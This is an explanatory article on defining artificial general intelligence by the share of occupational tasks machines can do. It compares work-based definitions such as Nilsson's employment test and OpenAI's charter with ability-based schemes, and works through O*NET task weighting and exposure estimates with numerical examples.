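# Defining AGI by the Occupational Tasks It Can Complete

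## What does it mean to define AGI by the work it can do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broadly human-level competence across many kinds of activity, unlike a program that only plays chess or only recognises faces. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the term's popularity to researchers of the late 1990s and early 2000s who thought their field had become too narrow. People who use the term have never agreed on an exact definition. Some define AGI by mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, while others define it by work and consider a machine generally intelligent when it can do what employers pay people to do. Under the work-based definition, one can try to measure progress toward AGI as the share of human jobs, or of the tasks within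 them, that machines can do to an acceptable standard.

An occupation is a kind of job that many people hold, such as nurse or budget analyst. An occupational task is a unit of work within an occupation, such as drawing blood or preparing a budget report. Economists who study automation describe jobs in terms of these tasks. *The Future of Employment*, a paper on computerisation, describes routine occupations as consisting mainly of tasks with well-defined procedures, which software can easily carry out. The US Department of Labor maintains O*NET, a database of occupations and the tasks, activities and abilities that each involves. Counting the tasks a machine can do shows progress that counting fully automated jobs would miss, such as when a machine can do half of a nurse's tasks.

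Tasks fall into three broad domains. Cognitive work consists of knowing, reasoning, judging and creating, as when a proofreader checks a contract for errors. Affective work depends on attention to others, emotional response, values and commitment, as when a home health aide calms a frightened patient. Psychomotor work depends on perception joined to skilled bodily movement, as when a mechanic tightens a bolt until it feels tight enough. Many occupations mix all three. A hairdresser, for example, works out what the customer wants, puts the customer at ease and cuts the hair. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected that machines would soon work in all three domains, reading Shakespeare, playing office politics and greasing a car.

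### Nilsson's employment test

In a 2005 article, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". In the Turing test, the best-known yardstick at the time, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. According to the extract in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, a program passes the employment test if it can perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform, and the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures the field's progress. Nilsson's lecture slides show the two tests side by side, under the question of how anyone would know that a machine was intelligent.

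Nilsson illustrated the employment test with 22 job titles from America's Job Bank, a listing service. They include paralegal, geographer, computer programmer, marriage counsellor, home health aide, dishwasher and roofer's helper, and cover all three domains. In *The Future of Work*, he wrote that the goal of "strong AI", as he used the term, is to automate every task that humans can perform, "cognitive as well as physical". He expected colleagues to complain that the employment test was far too hard. He answered that humans do all of these jobs, so anyone who finds the list unreasonable should explain what else "human-level" means.

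Nilsson first required a program to perform the jobs, but later in the article he required only the capability to automate them, whether or not anyone had done so. According to *What is AGI?*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, his reason was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. Counting the jobs that machines could take over, rather than those they already have, avoids mixing technical progress with changes in fashion, prices and law, but someone then has to devise a test for each job.

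MIRI suggested a fixed list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. But as Mitchell writes in Scientific American, a machine that scores well on a test for humans can't necessarily do what a human with the same score can do. Examiners assume that candidates have the abilities any adult has, so a driving exam doesn't test whether the candidate can explain a late delivery to an angry customer.

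The employment test also leaves open whether a single machine has to do all the jobs. Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs that people do. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted that goal for their research roadmap in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, because they considered human intelligence too varied for a fine-grained measure. Yet 22 special-purpose programs would get the same score on Nilsson's sample as one system that had learned all 22 jobs. MIRI would not call such a collection an AGI, because a set of narrow programs may not be able to apply what it has learned in one field to another. This distinction hardly matters for measuring how much human work machines can do, but it matters a good deal for predicting how they would handle a job outside the sample.

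### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported as new in April of that year, contains a much-quoted definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Outperforming humans is harder than doing a job acceptably, which was all that Nilsson required, but doing so at most work is easier than at all of it. "Highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs close human supervision. The charter contains nothing about cost, or about whether to measure "most" by hours worked, wages or the number of different tasks.

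The charter's definition doesn't exempt physical work either, since the work of plumbers and farmhands is economically valuable. Yet many people read definitions of AGI as if they covered only desk work. Mitchell says that when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, common definitions lost their connection with the physical world, and AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Two people can therefore quote the same sentence from the charter but have very different shares of the economy in mind.

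OpenAI has not kept to one wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. Altman (2026), who runs OpenAI, restated its mission in *Our principles* without defining AGI. He and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have also denied that the goal is to automate everything, as TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports. That denial is compatible with the charter, because a company can build systems that can outperform people at most work without wanting them to do all of it.

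Around the turn of 2026, the charter's definition failed to settle a dispute over whether a model was AGI. The writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed. She pointed to useful cognitive work the model could not yet do, such as running a vending machine at a profit, and to its weakness at learning on the job. Later models may do better on her examples, but her complaint about the wording still applies, because each reader can interpret a phrase like "virtually all" tasks differently. The charter has no list of tasks or pass mark that she or Ball could appeal to.

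### Every task, and the price of doing it

Economists who think about the far end of automation sometimes use a stricter definition, under which AGI exists when machines can do all economically useful tasks more productively than people. People could still have work to do in that case, so the definition does not predict who will do the work. Foresight Institute cites David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which holds that even the more productive of two parties generally gains from trade with the less productive one. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or give 4 haircuts in an hour, and a person can write 1 report or give 2 haircuts. If the person spends two hours giving 4 haircuts instead of writing 2 reports, the machine has an extra hour to write 100 reports. The gain disappears only if the machine is better at everything by the same factor. However, the person may not earn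 enough from the haircuts to live on.

A machine can meet the every-task standard on a given task and still cost too much for employers to use. For example, a robot may fold laundry faster than any cleaner but go unused because the cleaner costs less.

Some definitions of AGI include a price. Under one, AGI has arrived when a program, or a collection of programs, can do almost any human task at a cost competitive with a livable wage in a developed country. The programs must also be able to run businesses and do scientific research. Certain economic outcomes also count as evidence under this definition, such as sustained growth in world output of about 6 percent a year or a fall of at least 40 percent in the labour of a large sector. Outcomes of that size would be easy to notice, but they depend on more than what the programs can do. A long recession or a restrictive law could delay them for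 years after the capability existed.

Cooking, haircuts, car repair and construction are useful test cases for a definition that includes a price, since each is an ordinary trade and software alone cannot finish the work. A system that could only write the menu, suggest the haircut, name the faulty part and draw the house would not have completed any of the four jobs. A cooking program has a huge number of recipes and ratings to learn from, and machines can flip a patty or chop roughly, but cracking an egg or peeling a carrot takes finer control. Haircutting has no comparable data, because hardly anyone records the angle and pressure of the scissors. A mechanic has to diagnose a system of interacting parts before repairing any of them. A builder needs a design, for which plenty of blueprints exist, then permits under codes that vary by town, and then labour that is both heavy and precise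 on ground that is different at every site.

### What would half of all jobs mean?

A definition that doesn't require a system to do every task needs a threshold, and half is the obvious one. *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*, a forum post signed "Yitz", collects about twenty definitions and names most of them. "Lisy-Dusanian AGI" is a system that can replace more than half of all jobs humans can currently do, and a "plus" version can replace all of them cost-effectively. Yitz credits the basic idea to Viliam Lisý and the wording to Dušan Nešić, both professors, and admits to inventing most details of the conversation that introduces the definition.

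The list also includes a "Barnettian AGI", named after Matthew Barnett, who wrote a forecasting question on the subject. Its criteria have little to do with jobs. The system has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from human-readable instructions, and reach set scores on two benchmarks, one of general questions and the other of programming problems. Barnett replied under the post that he had since replaced these criteria with a longer and clearer specification of the Turing test alone, which removed the model assembly, the only manual task.

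In Yitz's retelling, the professor defends the half-of-jobs threshold by saying that an average human can do an average number of jobs after some training, and that an AGI should be no different. Yitz objects that nobody alive could do half of all jobs, so the definition describes a superintelligence rather than a human-level machine. A commenter on *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions* disagreed. He thought that with about three weeks of training and an understanding of every human language, he could do more than half of human jobs, because so many people work as cashiers, as clerks or on assembly lines. Another commenter replied that he could probably do the jobs held by half of all people, but probably not half of the distinct jobs in an official classification.

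The share of workers a machine can replace can be very different from the share of occupations it can do. Imagine a town of 100 workers in which 60 are cashiers and the other 40 each have a different occupation. A machine that can only do a cashier's job can replace 60 percent of the workers, but it can do only 1 of the 41 occupations, or about 2 percent. The machine is plainly not general by either measure, yet it can do "more than half of all jobs" if jobs are counted by worker rather than by occupation.

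Yitz's objection applies to most work-based definitions. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* goes further, arguing that absurdly demanding definitions hide how fast AI is improving and confuse the public. MIRI had conceded in 2013 that its list of vocational exams was a bit unfair, since probably no single human could pass them all. It added that many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them if they could spend a lifetime training for each, and that an AGI could presumably train much faster. Another reply, from the comments on Yitz's post, is that general intelligence can be a claim about humans in aggregate. The objection is strong against using the employment test to decide whether a particular system should be called intelligent. It is much weaker against Nilsson's fraction, which measures how much of a whole society's work machines can do, because nobody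 expects one person to do all of that work.

### The five choices

Definitions of AGI that sound alike often differ in the details. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner lists several such differences, including whether AI must match or exceed humans, and whether the definition covers all tasks or only cognitive ones. Definitions based on work differ on five points: which tasks count, what standard of success applies, how much the work may cost, how much human help is allowed, and what share of the tasks is enough.

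The hardest part of this definition is choosing the tasks. The roboticist Rodney Brooks avoided a long list by choosing two specific jobs for an AGI agent, and conceded that he could just as well have chosen others. Google DeepMind researchers proposed graded levels of AGI in 2023 but, as Scientific American points out, didn't specify which tasks to test. A list also needs a date, because work changes over time. A list from 1800 would consist largely of farm work, and a machine could master it without being able to do most of the work in a modern economy.

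A definition can require a system to do acceptable work, better work than people do, or something in between. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* adds time to this standard. It defines a "t-AGI" as a system that outperforms most human experts at most kinds of cognitive work when each expert has time *t* for the job, so a system can qualify as a one-minute AGI but not as a one-hour AGI. A one-second AGI recognises objects in pictures, while a one-hour AGI handles most tasks in white-collar jobs, such as diagnosing a patient or giving a legal opinion.

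Human help is easy to overlook when defining AGI by the work it can do. If a program drafts a contract in a minute and a lawyer then spends an hour repairing it, the program has saved labour but has not completed the task end to end. A definition that ignores the lawyer's hour will credit machines with work that still takes a professional to finish. The cost of the task should also include the lawyer's time.

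Finally, whether a system meets the required share depends on which tasks are on the list. Suppose cognitive tasks carry 60 percent of the total weight, and a system can do all of them but no tasks that require physical work or sympathy. It would meet any definition that requires "most" tasks, but not one that requires every task on the list, however much better it became at cognitive work.

| Definition | Which tasks | Standard | Cost | Human help | Share |
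|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Jobs that people do for pay, manual ones included | Acceptable | Unspecified | None, in MIRI's version | The jobs on the list; a fraction marks progress |
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Better than humans | Unspecified | Little ("highly autonomous") | Most |
| Every-task definition | Economically useful tasks | More productive than people | Unspecified | Unspecified | All |
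| Livable-wage definition | Human tasks, plus running businesses and doing research | Unspecified | Competitive with a livable wage | Unspecified | Almost any |
| Half-of-jobs definition | Jobs that humans can currently do | Good enough to replace the worker | Unspecified; cost-effective in the "plus" version | None, if "replace" is literal | More than half; all in the "plus" version |

No single source appears to define AGI by a list of occupational tasks that spans the cognitive, affective and psychomotor domains. The scheme combines Nilsson's fraction of jobs, task lists like O*NET's, and the division into those three domains, which comes from education research. The closest precedent is the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, which describes two exploratory studies in which experts rated AI and robotics on 13 tasks from six occupations. The OECD chose the tasks to cover reasoning,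 language and sensory-motor skill at different levels of complexity. These capabilities do not include emotional work. Thirteen tasks may be enough to try out rating methods, which was the OECD's aim, but they are far too few to estimate what share of human work a machine can do.

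## Why measure work rather than mental abilities?

Any list of occupational tasks can be too short, too American or out of date. The main rival approach, the ability-based definition, replaces the list with tests of the mental abilities that people use in every job. Three papers lay the groundwork for this approach, two of them from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind.

### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does that well. An "Emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one beats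 everybody. The comparison group includes only people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of literate, fluent adults. A general system must reach a grade on most cognitive tasks to earn it. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and similar systems Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most tasks, which made them "Emerging AGI".

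This scheme falls between the two approaches because it grades tasks. Morris and colleagues want tests built from real tasks that people value, and like Nilsson they measure what a system can do, not whether it has been deployed. Unlike Nilsson, they treat physical skill as an extra that makes a system more general, while requiring the system to learn new skills and ask for help when it needs it. They note that most definitions leave out physical tasks and that robots seem to lag behind software. Neither point shows that physical work takes less intelligence, and leaving out the tasks where systems lag will make progress look faster than it is.

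They also object to OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work, for two reasons. First, economic value seems to require deployment, which law or ethics may prevent. This is a reason not to count revenue or lost jobs, but an examiner can test whether a system can do a job without deploying it. Second, some signs of intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no clear price. This is a fair point, though much unpaid activity has a paid counterpart. Nursery workers, for example, are paid to comfort children, which parents do for free.

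Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks to test or what share of them a system must pass. They expected that share to be very high but probably below 100 percent, and they wanted a test that people could keep adding to.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental skills. It uses a fixed list of skills drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. Psychologists developed this theory by giving people many mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well.

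Each of the ten broad abilities is worth 10 percent, split among narrower abilities. In long-term memory storage, for example, a system can earn 4 percent for linking unrelated pieces of information, such as a face and a name, 3 percent for recalling the gist of stories and events, and 3 percent for recalling things exactly. A person scores the system on each narrow ability and adds up the points, and a total of 100 percent counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models this way. Their scores date from October 2025 and don't cover later models.

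| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

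Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. A system could score 90 percent with nothing for memory storage and have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores, and they admit that other weights would be reasonable. An office assistant who forgot every evening what she had learned that day would lose only ten points on this scale but would fail at most projects that last a week.

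Hendrycks and colleagues left out motor skill and touch because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and actuators. That boundary is hard to maintain, since their speed tests include moving a mouse pointer, and a mechanic who feels that a bolt is tight enough uses judgement as well as touch.

"A Definition of AGI" leaves specialised economic know-how out of its definition because no single educated adult has the know-how of every trade. This avoids the complaint that work-based definitions demand more than any human can do. The paper uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks. It also declines to define AGI by economic value, because the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. That is a good argument against a profit threshold, such as the $100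 billion that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, but a weak one against counting tasks, since an iPhone on its own can do very few of the tasks in anyone's job.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues thought that earlier schemes, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, covered too little of human cognition and compared systems too loosely with people. They list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

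Examiners would give a system private tests that it could not have seen in training, then give the same tests, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The system's score for each faculty is the percentage of the sample it outperforms, and there is no overall score. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings. Burnell and colleagues illustrated the method with invented systems and did not score any real ones. They considered existing tests inadequate, with large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

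This scheme includes some physical skill, because "generation" covers control of a body or a robot. But Burnell and colleagues do not discuss touch, smell or the sense of temperature in detail. They agree that these senses could help a system cook or manufacture things, but think their importance for intelligence is unclear.

The comparison group can greatly change a system's score. Suppose a system translates Finnish into English better than any amateur but worse than any professional. It would score near the top compared with a representative sample of adults, few of whom read Finnish, but near the bottom compared with skilled translators, the group Morris and colleagues would use. An employer who needs a contract translated cares about the comparison with skilled translators.

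### The case for abilities

A test of mental abilities doesn't need rewriting whenever an industry disappears, because those abilities remain useful after particular jobs disappear. A clerk in 1900 and a clerk today have few tasks in common, but both need to read, remember and reason.

Ability tests can also show why a system fails. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, give the example of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Models did worse than most humans when given the puzzles as images. When the same puzzles were described in words, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most humans. The models therefore seem to have trouble seeing the pattern rather than reasoning about it, so an engineer would know to work on vision. A failed work task seldom isolates the cause so clearly. Khoja, a co-author of *A Definition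 of AGI*, used that paper's list of gaps to forecast a 50 percent chance that some company will release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028. He expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except long-term memory, which he thought would need a breakthrough.

Diagnosis matters most when a system works around a missing ability. Current models can make up for missing long-term memory by rereading a very long record of past work, and they can search the internet for facts they do not reliably recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. A work test would credit the system anyway, which is usually the right result for an employer, because people use notes and search engines too. But rereading stops working once a task requires weeks of accumulated experience, so a list of one-hour tasks would never expose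 that failure.

A third argument is that people remember and reason in every economy, whereas O*NET describes American jobs. But the tests are less universal than the abilities they measure. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral, and one of their sample questions asks who is president of the United States.

### The case for work

A work test needs less interpretation than a test of mental abilities. If someone wants to know whether a machine can prepare a budget report, she can ask it for one and have an accountant check the result. A good score on a memory test supports the same conclusion only if machines that score well also prepare good budget reports, and evidence of that link in humans may not apply to machines. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues,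 2026) points out that human mental tests assume the test-taker is a human adult. A model may pass a test of whether it understands other people's beliefs because it has seen many similar puzzles, and then fail in a new situation. Burnell and colleagues accept that the link between the faculties they describe and performance on real tasks still has to be shown.

Work tests can also give misleading results, because a developer can train a system on the test's tasks, or a set of narrow programs can pass, as they could with Nilsson's sample of jobs. Keeping the tasks secret helps with the first problem. For the second, examiners can keep adding unfamiliar tasks, as Morris and colleagues proposed for their own test.

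Results about work also matter directly to the people who do it. Knowing that software now closes a month's accounts without help is much more useful to a bookkeeper than knowing that a model has gained four points in visual processing. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score for mental abilities does not directly predict automation.

Finally, a list of occupational tasks already includes emotional and physical work, because employers pay for both. Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skill across several abilities. Their tests check whether a system can recognise an expression or work out what somebody knows, but calming a frightened patient takes more than that. Supporters of ability tests could add items for comforting people and handling objects, and DeepMind's list already includes responding appropriately in social situations. But such items become more like samples of work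 as they become more realistic.

### Following one task through the mapping

*Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) links 59 work tasks to 14 cognitive abilities, and those abilities to 328 benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI researchers compare systems. The tasks came from O*NET and two surveys of workers. Linking tasks to benchmarks through abilities makes it possible to use benchmarks that don't resemble any ordinary job. For example, few people play chess for a living, but a program needs to plan to play it well, and many jobs also require planning.

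One of the 59 tasks is "resolving conflicts and negotiating". Six researchers each marked the abilities that the task absolutely requires:

- All six marked communication, emotion and self-control, and social interaction.
- Five marked comprehension and expression.
- Four marked metacognition.
- Three marked planning.
- Two marked quantitative and logical reasoning.
- One marked memory, one marked attention, and one marked conceptual learning.

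Tolan and colleagues then kept only the abilities with at least two votes for each task and gave them all the same value. Negotiation is therefore recorded as requiring logical reasoning and communication equally, and memory not at all. Standing, which can be the hardest part of a shop assistant's day, is another of the 59 tasks and is recorded as requiring no abilities.

They next combined the tasks into a profile for each of 119 occupations, giving more weight to tasks that the occupation involves more. These profiles don't list negotiation separately, so a manager's communication score combines negotiating with writing letters and every other task that requires communication.

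The method also loses information on the AI side. Tolan and colleagues estimated research effort by counting the papers, news items and other documents that mentioned each benchmark. They did not record how well AI systems performed, because results on different tests are hard to compare. In their data, which end in 2018, researchers put a lot of effort into quantitative and logical reasoning and almost none into social interaction. Negotiation therefore raises an occupation's exposure to AI more through logical reasoning than through social interaction, although all six researchers considered social interaction essential to negotiation and only two considered logical reasoning essential.

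The last step is a weighted average across abilities, so strength in one can hide the absence of another. In a real negotiation, someone who cannot tell what the other side wants will usually fail, even if her arithmetic is excellent. The method ranks doctors, teachers and office clerks as more exposed to AI than cleaners and waiters. Tolan and colleagues do not claim that AI can do the work of the occupations near the top, and they think it is more likely to help those workers than replace them.

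Prunty and colleagues measured performance instead of research effort. They had two language models rate, from 0 to 5, how much each of about 19,500 benchmark questions draws on various mental capabilities. They then estimated six AI systems' levels on each capability from the questions each system got right and wrong. They compare these estimates to knowing that an athlete can jump two metres, which predicts her next jump better than knowing that she cleared 85 percent of her past attempts.

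In a survey for the work side, 410 employees each chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, then divided 100 points among the five capabilities that each activity needed most. They answered questions about their own work, which they know well, rather than judging AI systems that will soon be out of date. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its capabilities, weighted by the points employees gave them.

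"Building rapport", which is closely related to negotiation, is one of the 18 activities. It depends more than most on social cognition and language, and all six systems did well at both. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked third of the six at building rapport. But the benchmarks consist mainly of text, so they are little use for testing whether a system notices a customer's tone of voice. The researchers also dropped prospective memory, which a salesperson uses when she remembers to call a client back, because the two language models gave conflicting ratings of how much of it each question required. They merged the remaining 16 capabilities into eight groups and assumed that a system was equally good at everything within a group.

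The points show how important a capability is to an activity but not how much of it the activity demands. A chat with a regular customer and a meeting with a furious one may need the same capabilities in the same proportions, but the meeting needs far more of them. Prunty and colleagues therefore offer their scores as a way to compare systems and choose candidates for a trial, not as probabilities of success. The activity also made little difference to the comparison, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18. The researchers did not measure physical skill, though their sample included warehouse workers and mechanics, and they still gave "tool use" a suitability score.

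A machine may also do a task differently from a person. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning and practised procedures, while AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns. An accurate profile of what programming demands from people could therefore still predict a machine's results badly. They conclude that only results from actual use can show where such profiles fail. Burnell and colleagues likewise recommend trials on complete pieces of work for deciding whether to deploy a system and predicting its economic effects, and cognitive tests for explaining its failures.

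## How is the share of tasks counted?

To measure what share of human work a machine can do, a researcher needs a list of tasks, a judgment of whether the machine can do each one, and a weight for each, so that a yearly phone call doesn't count as much as a month of data entry. Most researchers take the list from O*NET. They usually rely on the opinions of people or language models for the judgments, because testing a machine on thousands of tasks would be slow and expensive.

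### How O*NET divides work

O*NET lists task statements for each of about 900 occupations. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) gives a total of about 20,000 statements, while *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) gives about 18,000 unique ones. Totals vary with the edition of the database and with how researchers treat repeated statements.

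The database also groups similar tasks from different occupations into 2,087 detailed work activities, such as "examine crime scenes to obtain evidence". It groups these into 332 intermediate activities, and those into 41 general ones. A researcher can rate 41 activities quickly, but each rating then has to fit many occupations. Putka and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Rakesh Kochhar in which people sorted the general activities into 16 with high exposure to AI, 16 with medium exposure and 9 with low exposure. Each activity got the same rating in every occupation that involved it, even if the work differed in practice.

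O*NET asks people who hold a job to rate its tasks. For each task, they report whether it is part of their job and, if so, choose one of seven frequencies, from about once a year to hourly or more. Importance has a separate scale of 1 to 5, and O*NET labels each task as core or supplemental to its occupation. According to Bouquet and Sheffi, only about 12,500 tasks have ratings for relevance and frequency, so weighting by frequency leaves out nearly a third of the list.

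### The task-share formula

The task share is

S = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if the AI completes task *i* to the stated standard and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the task's weight. In words, S is the total weight of the tasks the AI can complete, divided by the total weight of all the tasks on the list.

Take an invented bookkeeper with four tasks:

| Task | Importance | Share of time | Can the AI complete it? |
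|---|---|---|---|
| Recording transactions | 3 | 60% | Yes |
| Checking bank statements | 4 | 20% | Yes |
| Chasing late payers | 3 | 15% | No |
| Advising the owner | 5 | 5% | No |

If every task has the same weight, the AI covers two tasks out of four, or 50 percent of the job. Weighting by importance gives 7 points out of 15, or 47 percent. Weighting by working time gives 80 percent.

A simple count depends on how finely the work is divided. Splitting "recording transactions" into sales, purchases and wages would raise the AI's score from two tasks in four to four in six, although neither the job nor the AI had changed. Weighting tasks by working time avoids this problem, because the pieces of a task together take as long as the whole. Weighting by importance ratings is less sound, because a task rated 5 doesn't necessarily matter five times as much as one rated 1. The ratings are also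 a poor guide to time, since a pilot may rate handling an engine failure as vital but never have to do it.

The share for several occupations combined also depends on whether each occupation counts equally or in proportion to its number of workers. Suppose AI can do the tasks that take up 80 percent of a bookkeeper's time and 20 percent of a care worker's. The plain average is 50 percent. But if there are 1 million bookkeepers and 3 million care workers, AI can do the work of the equivalent of 800,000 bookkeepers and 600,000 care workers. That is 1.4 million workers out of 4 million, or 35 percent.

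Now suppose a bookkeeper earns $60,000 a year and a care worker $30,000. Employers spend $60 billion on bookkeepers and $90 billion on care workers. The AI covers $48 billion of the bookkeeping and $18 billion of the care, which is $66 billion out of $150 billion, or 44 percent.

The three figures measure different things, so none of them is the true one. Weighting by employment shows how much of people's working time a machine could take over. The plain average comes closest to measuring generality, since a machine can't get a high score by mastering one very common job. Weighting by wages is closest to the "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter, but it also makes badly paid work count for less. The care workers in the example are 75 percent of the workforce but receive 60 percent of the pay, so a machine that is good at comforting and lifting people would score lower by wages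 than by employment. None of these weights reflects how complex a task is.

### Estimating how long tasks take

O*NET has no data on how long tasks take, so Bouquet and Sheffi estimate working time from frequency. They convert each answer on the frequency scale into a number of times per year. Daily becomes 260, and hourly or more becomes 2,080, the number of hours in a full working year. They then allow for workers who never do the task. If 80 percent of the workers in an occupation do a task daily and the rest never do it, its expected frequency is 0.8 × 260, or 208 times a year. The task's share is its expected frequency divided by the total for all the tasks in the occupation.

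Weighting tasks by frequency gives a share of working time only if all of an occupation's tasks take equally long each time, and they often don't. Suppose a bookkeeper answers a two-minute email every working hour and spends two weeks a year on the annual accounts. The emails take about 69 hours a year and the accounts take 80, but weighting by frequency counts the emails 2,080 times as much as the accounts.

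Bouquet and Sheffi tested this assumption by supposing that non-routine tasks take longer than routine ones. If they take twice as long, the original shares explain 86 percent of the variation in the corrected ones. If they take five times as long, the figure is 56 percent. Bouquet and Sheffi consider their estimates robust, partly because they think task durations are unlikely to differ by more than ten to one. But the bookkeeper's accounts take 2,400 times as long as one of her emails, and a test that lengthens all non-routine tasks by the same factor can't detect differences among them. Bouquet and Sheffi propose checking their estimates against surveys of how people spend their time, which would be much better evidence.

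If the estimates are roughly right, a few tasks take up much of the working day. The top three tasks take up about 31 percent of working time in the average occupation. Across the economy, the top 1 percent of tasks, about 85 of them, account for 18 percent of labour and 23 percent of wages. A machine's score could therefore depend heavily on a small number of tasks. These time shares agree only moderately with weights based on importance or on O*NET's core and supplemental labels, so a researcher can't substitute one measure for another.

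### Would AI halve the time?

The best-known guesses at what AI can do come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Their raters judged whether access to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half without lowering the quality. There are three possible labels:

- **E0:** an LLM would not save that much time.
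- **E1:** an LLM would save that much time on its own.
- **E2:** an LLM would save that much time only with additional software built around it.

The strictest score for an occupation counts only the E1 tasks, a middle score adds the E2 tasks at half weight, and the most generous score counts both in full. A job with five E0 tasks, one E1 task and four E2 tasks would score 10, 30 or 50 percent if all its tasks had equal weight, but Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. Putka and colleagues report that people labelled the detailed work activities and some of the tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled all 19,265 tasks.

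The headline result was that about 80 percent of American workers have at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed to LLMs. This is a share of workers, though people can easily mistake it for a share of tasks. It is compatible with the average worker having anywhere from 8 percent to almost 82 percent of their tasks exposed. The average would be 8 percent if those workers had exactly 10 percent of their tasks exposed and everyone else had none. It would be almost 82 percent if all of those workers' tasks were exposed and everyone else were just under the 10 percent line.

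Exposure is also different from completion. If an LLM's draft lets an analyst finish a report in 25 minutes instead of an hour, the task is exposed, but cᵢ should be 0 because she still has to correct the draft. Counting exposed tasks as completed therefore exaggerates what AI can do without help.

Bouquet and Sheffi combined these labels with their estimates of working time. E1 tasks made up about 15 percent of both labour and wages. E2 tasks made up 42 percent of labour but 51 percent of wages, because office work tends to pay better than the manual work that dominates E0. Total exposure is therefore 57 percent by labour and 66 percent by wages. Leaving out E2 tasks lowers it to about 15 percent by either measure. The total depends far more on which AI systems are credited than on whether tasks are weighted by labour or wages.

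### Could AI learn the task?

Exposure ratings go out of date as AI improves. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) tries to look ahead by rating how well developers could teach each task through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a system attempts a task many times and receives a reward when it does well.

They used language models to rate 17,951 O*NET tasks. A task that requires a body, such as scrubbing a floor, automatically scores zero, and 44 percent of the tasks failed at this step. The models gave every other task a score from 1 to 10 on each of eight points:

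- how reliably someone can check the result
- how cheaply developers can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information the AI can see
- how little the task varies from one case to the next
- how short the chain of decisions is
- how quickly and precisely feedback arrives
- how easily software can operate the necessary tools
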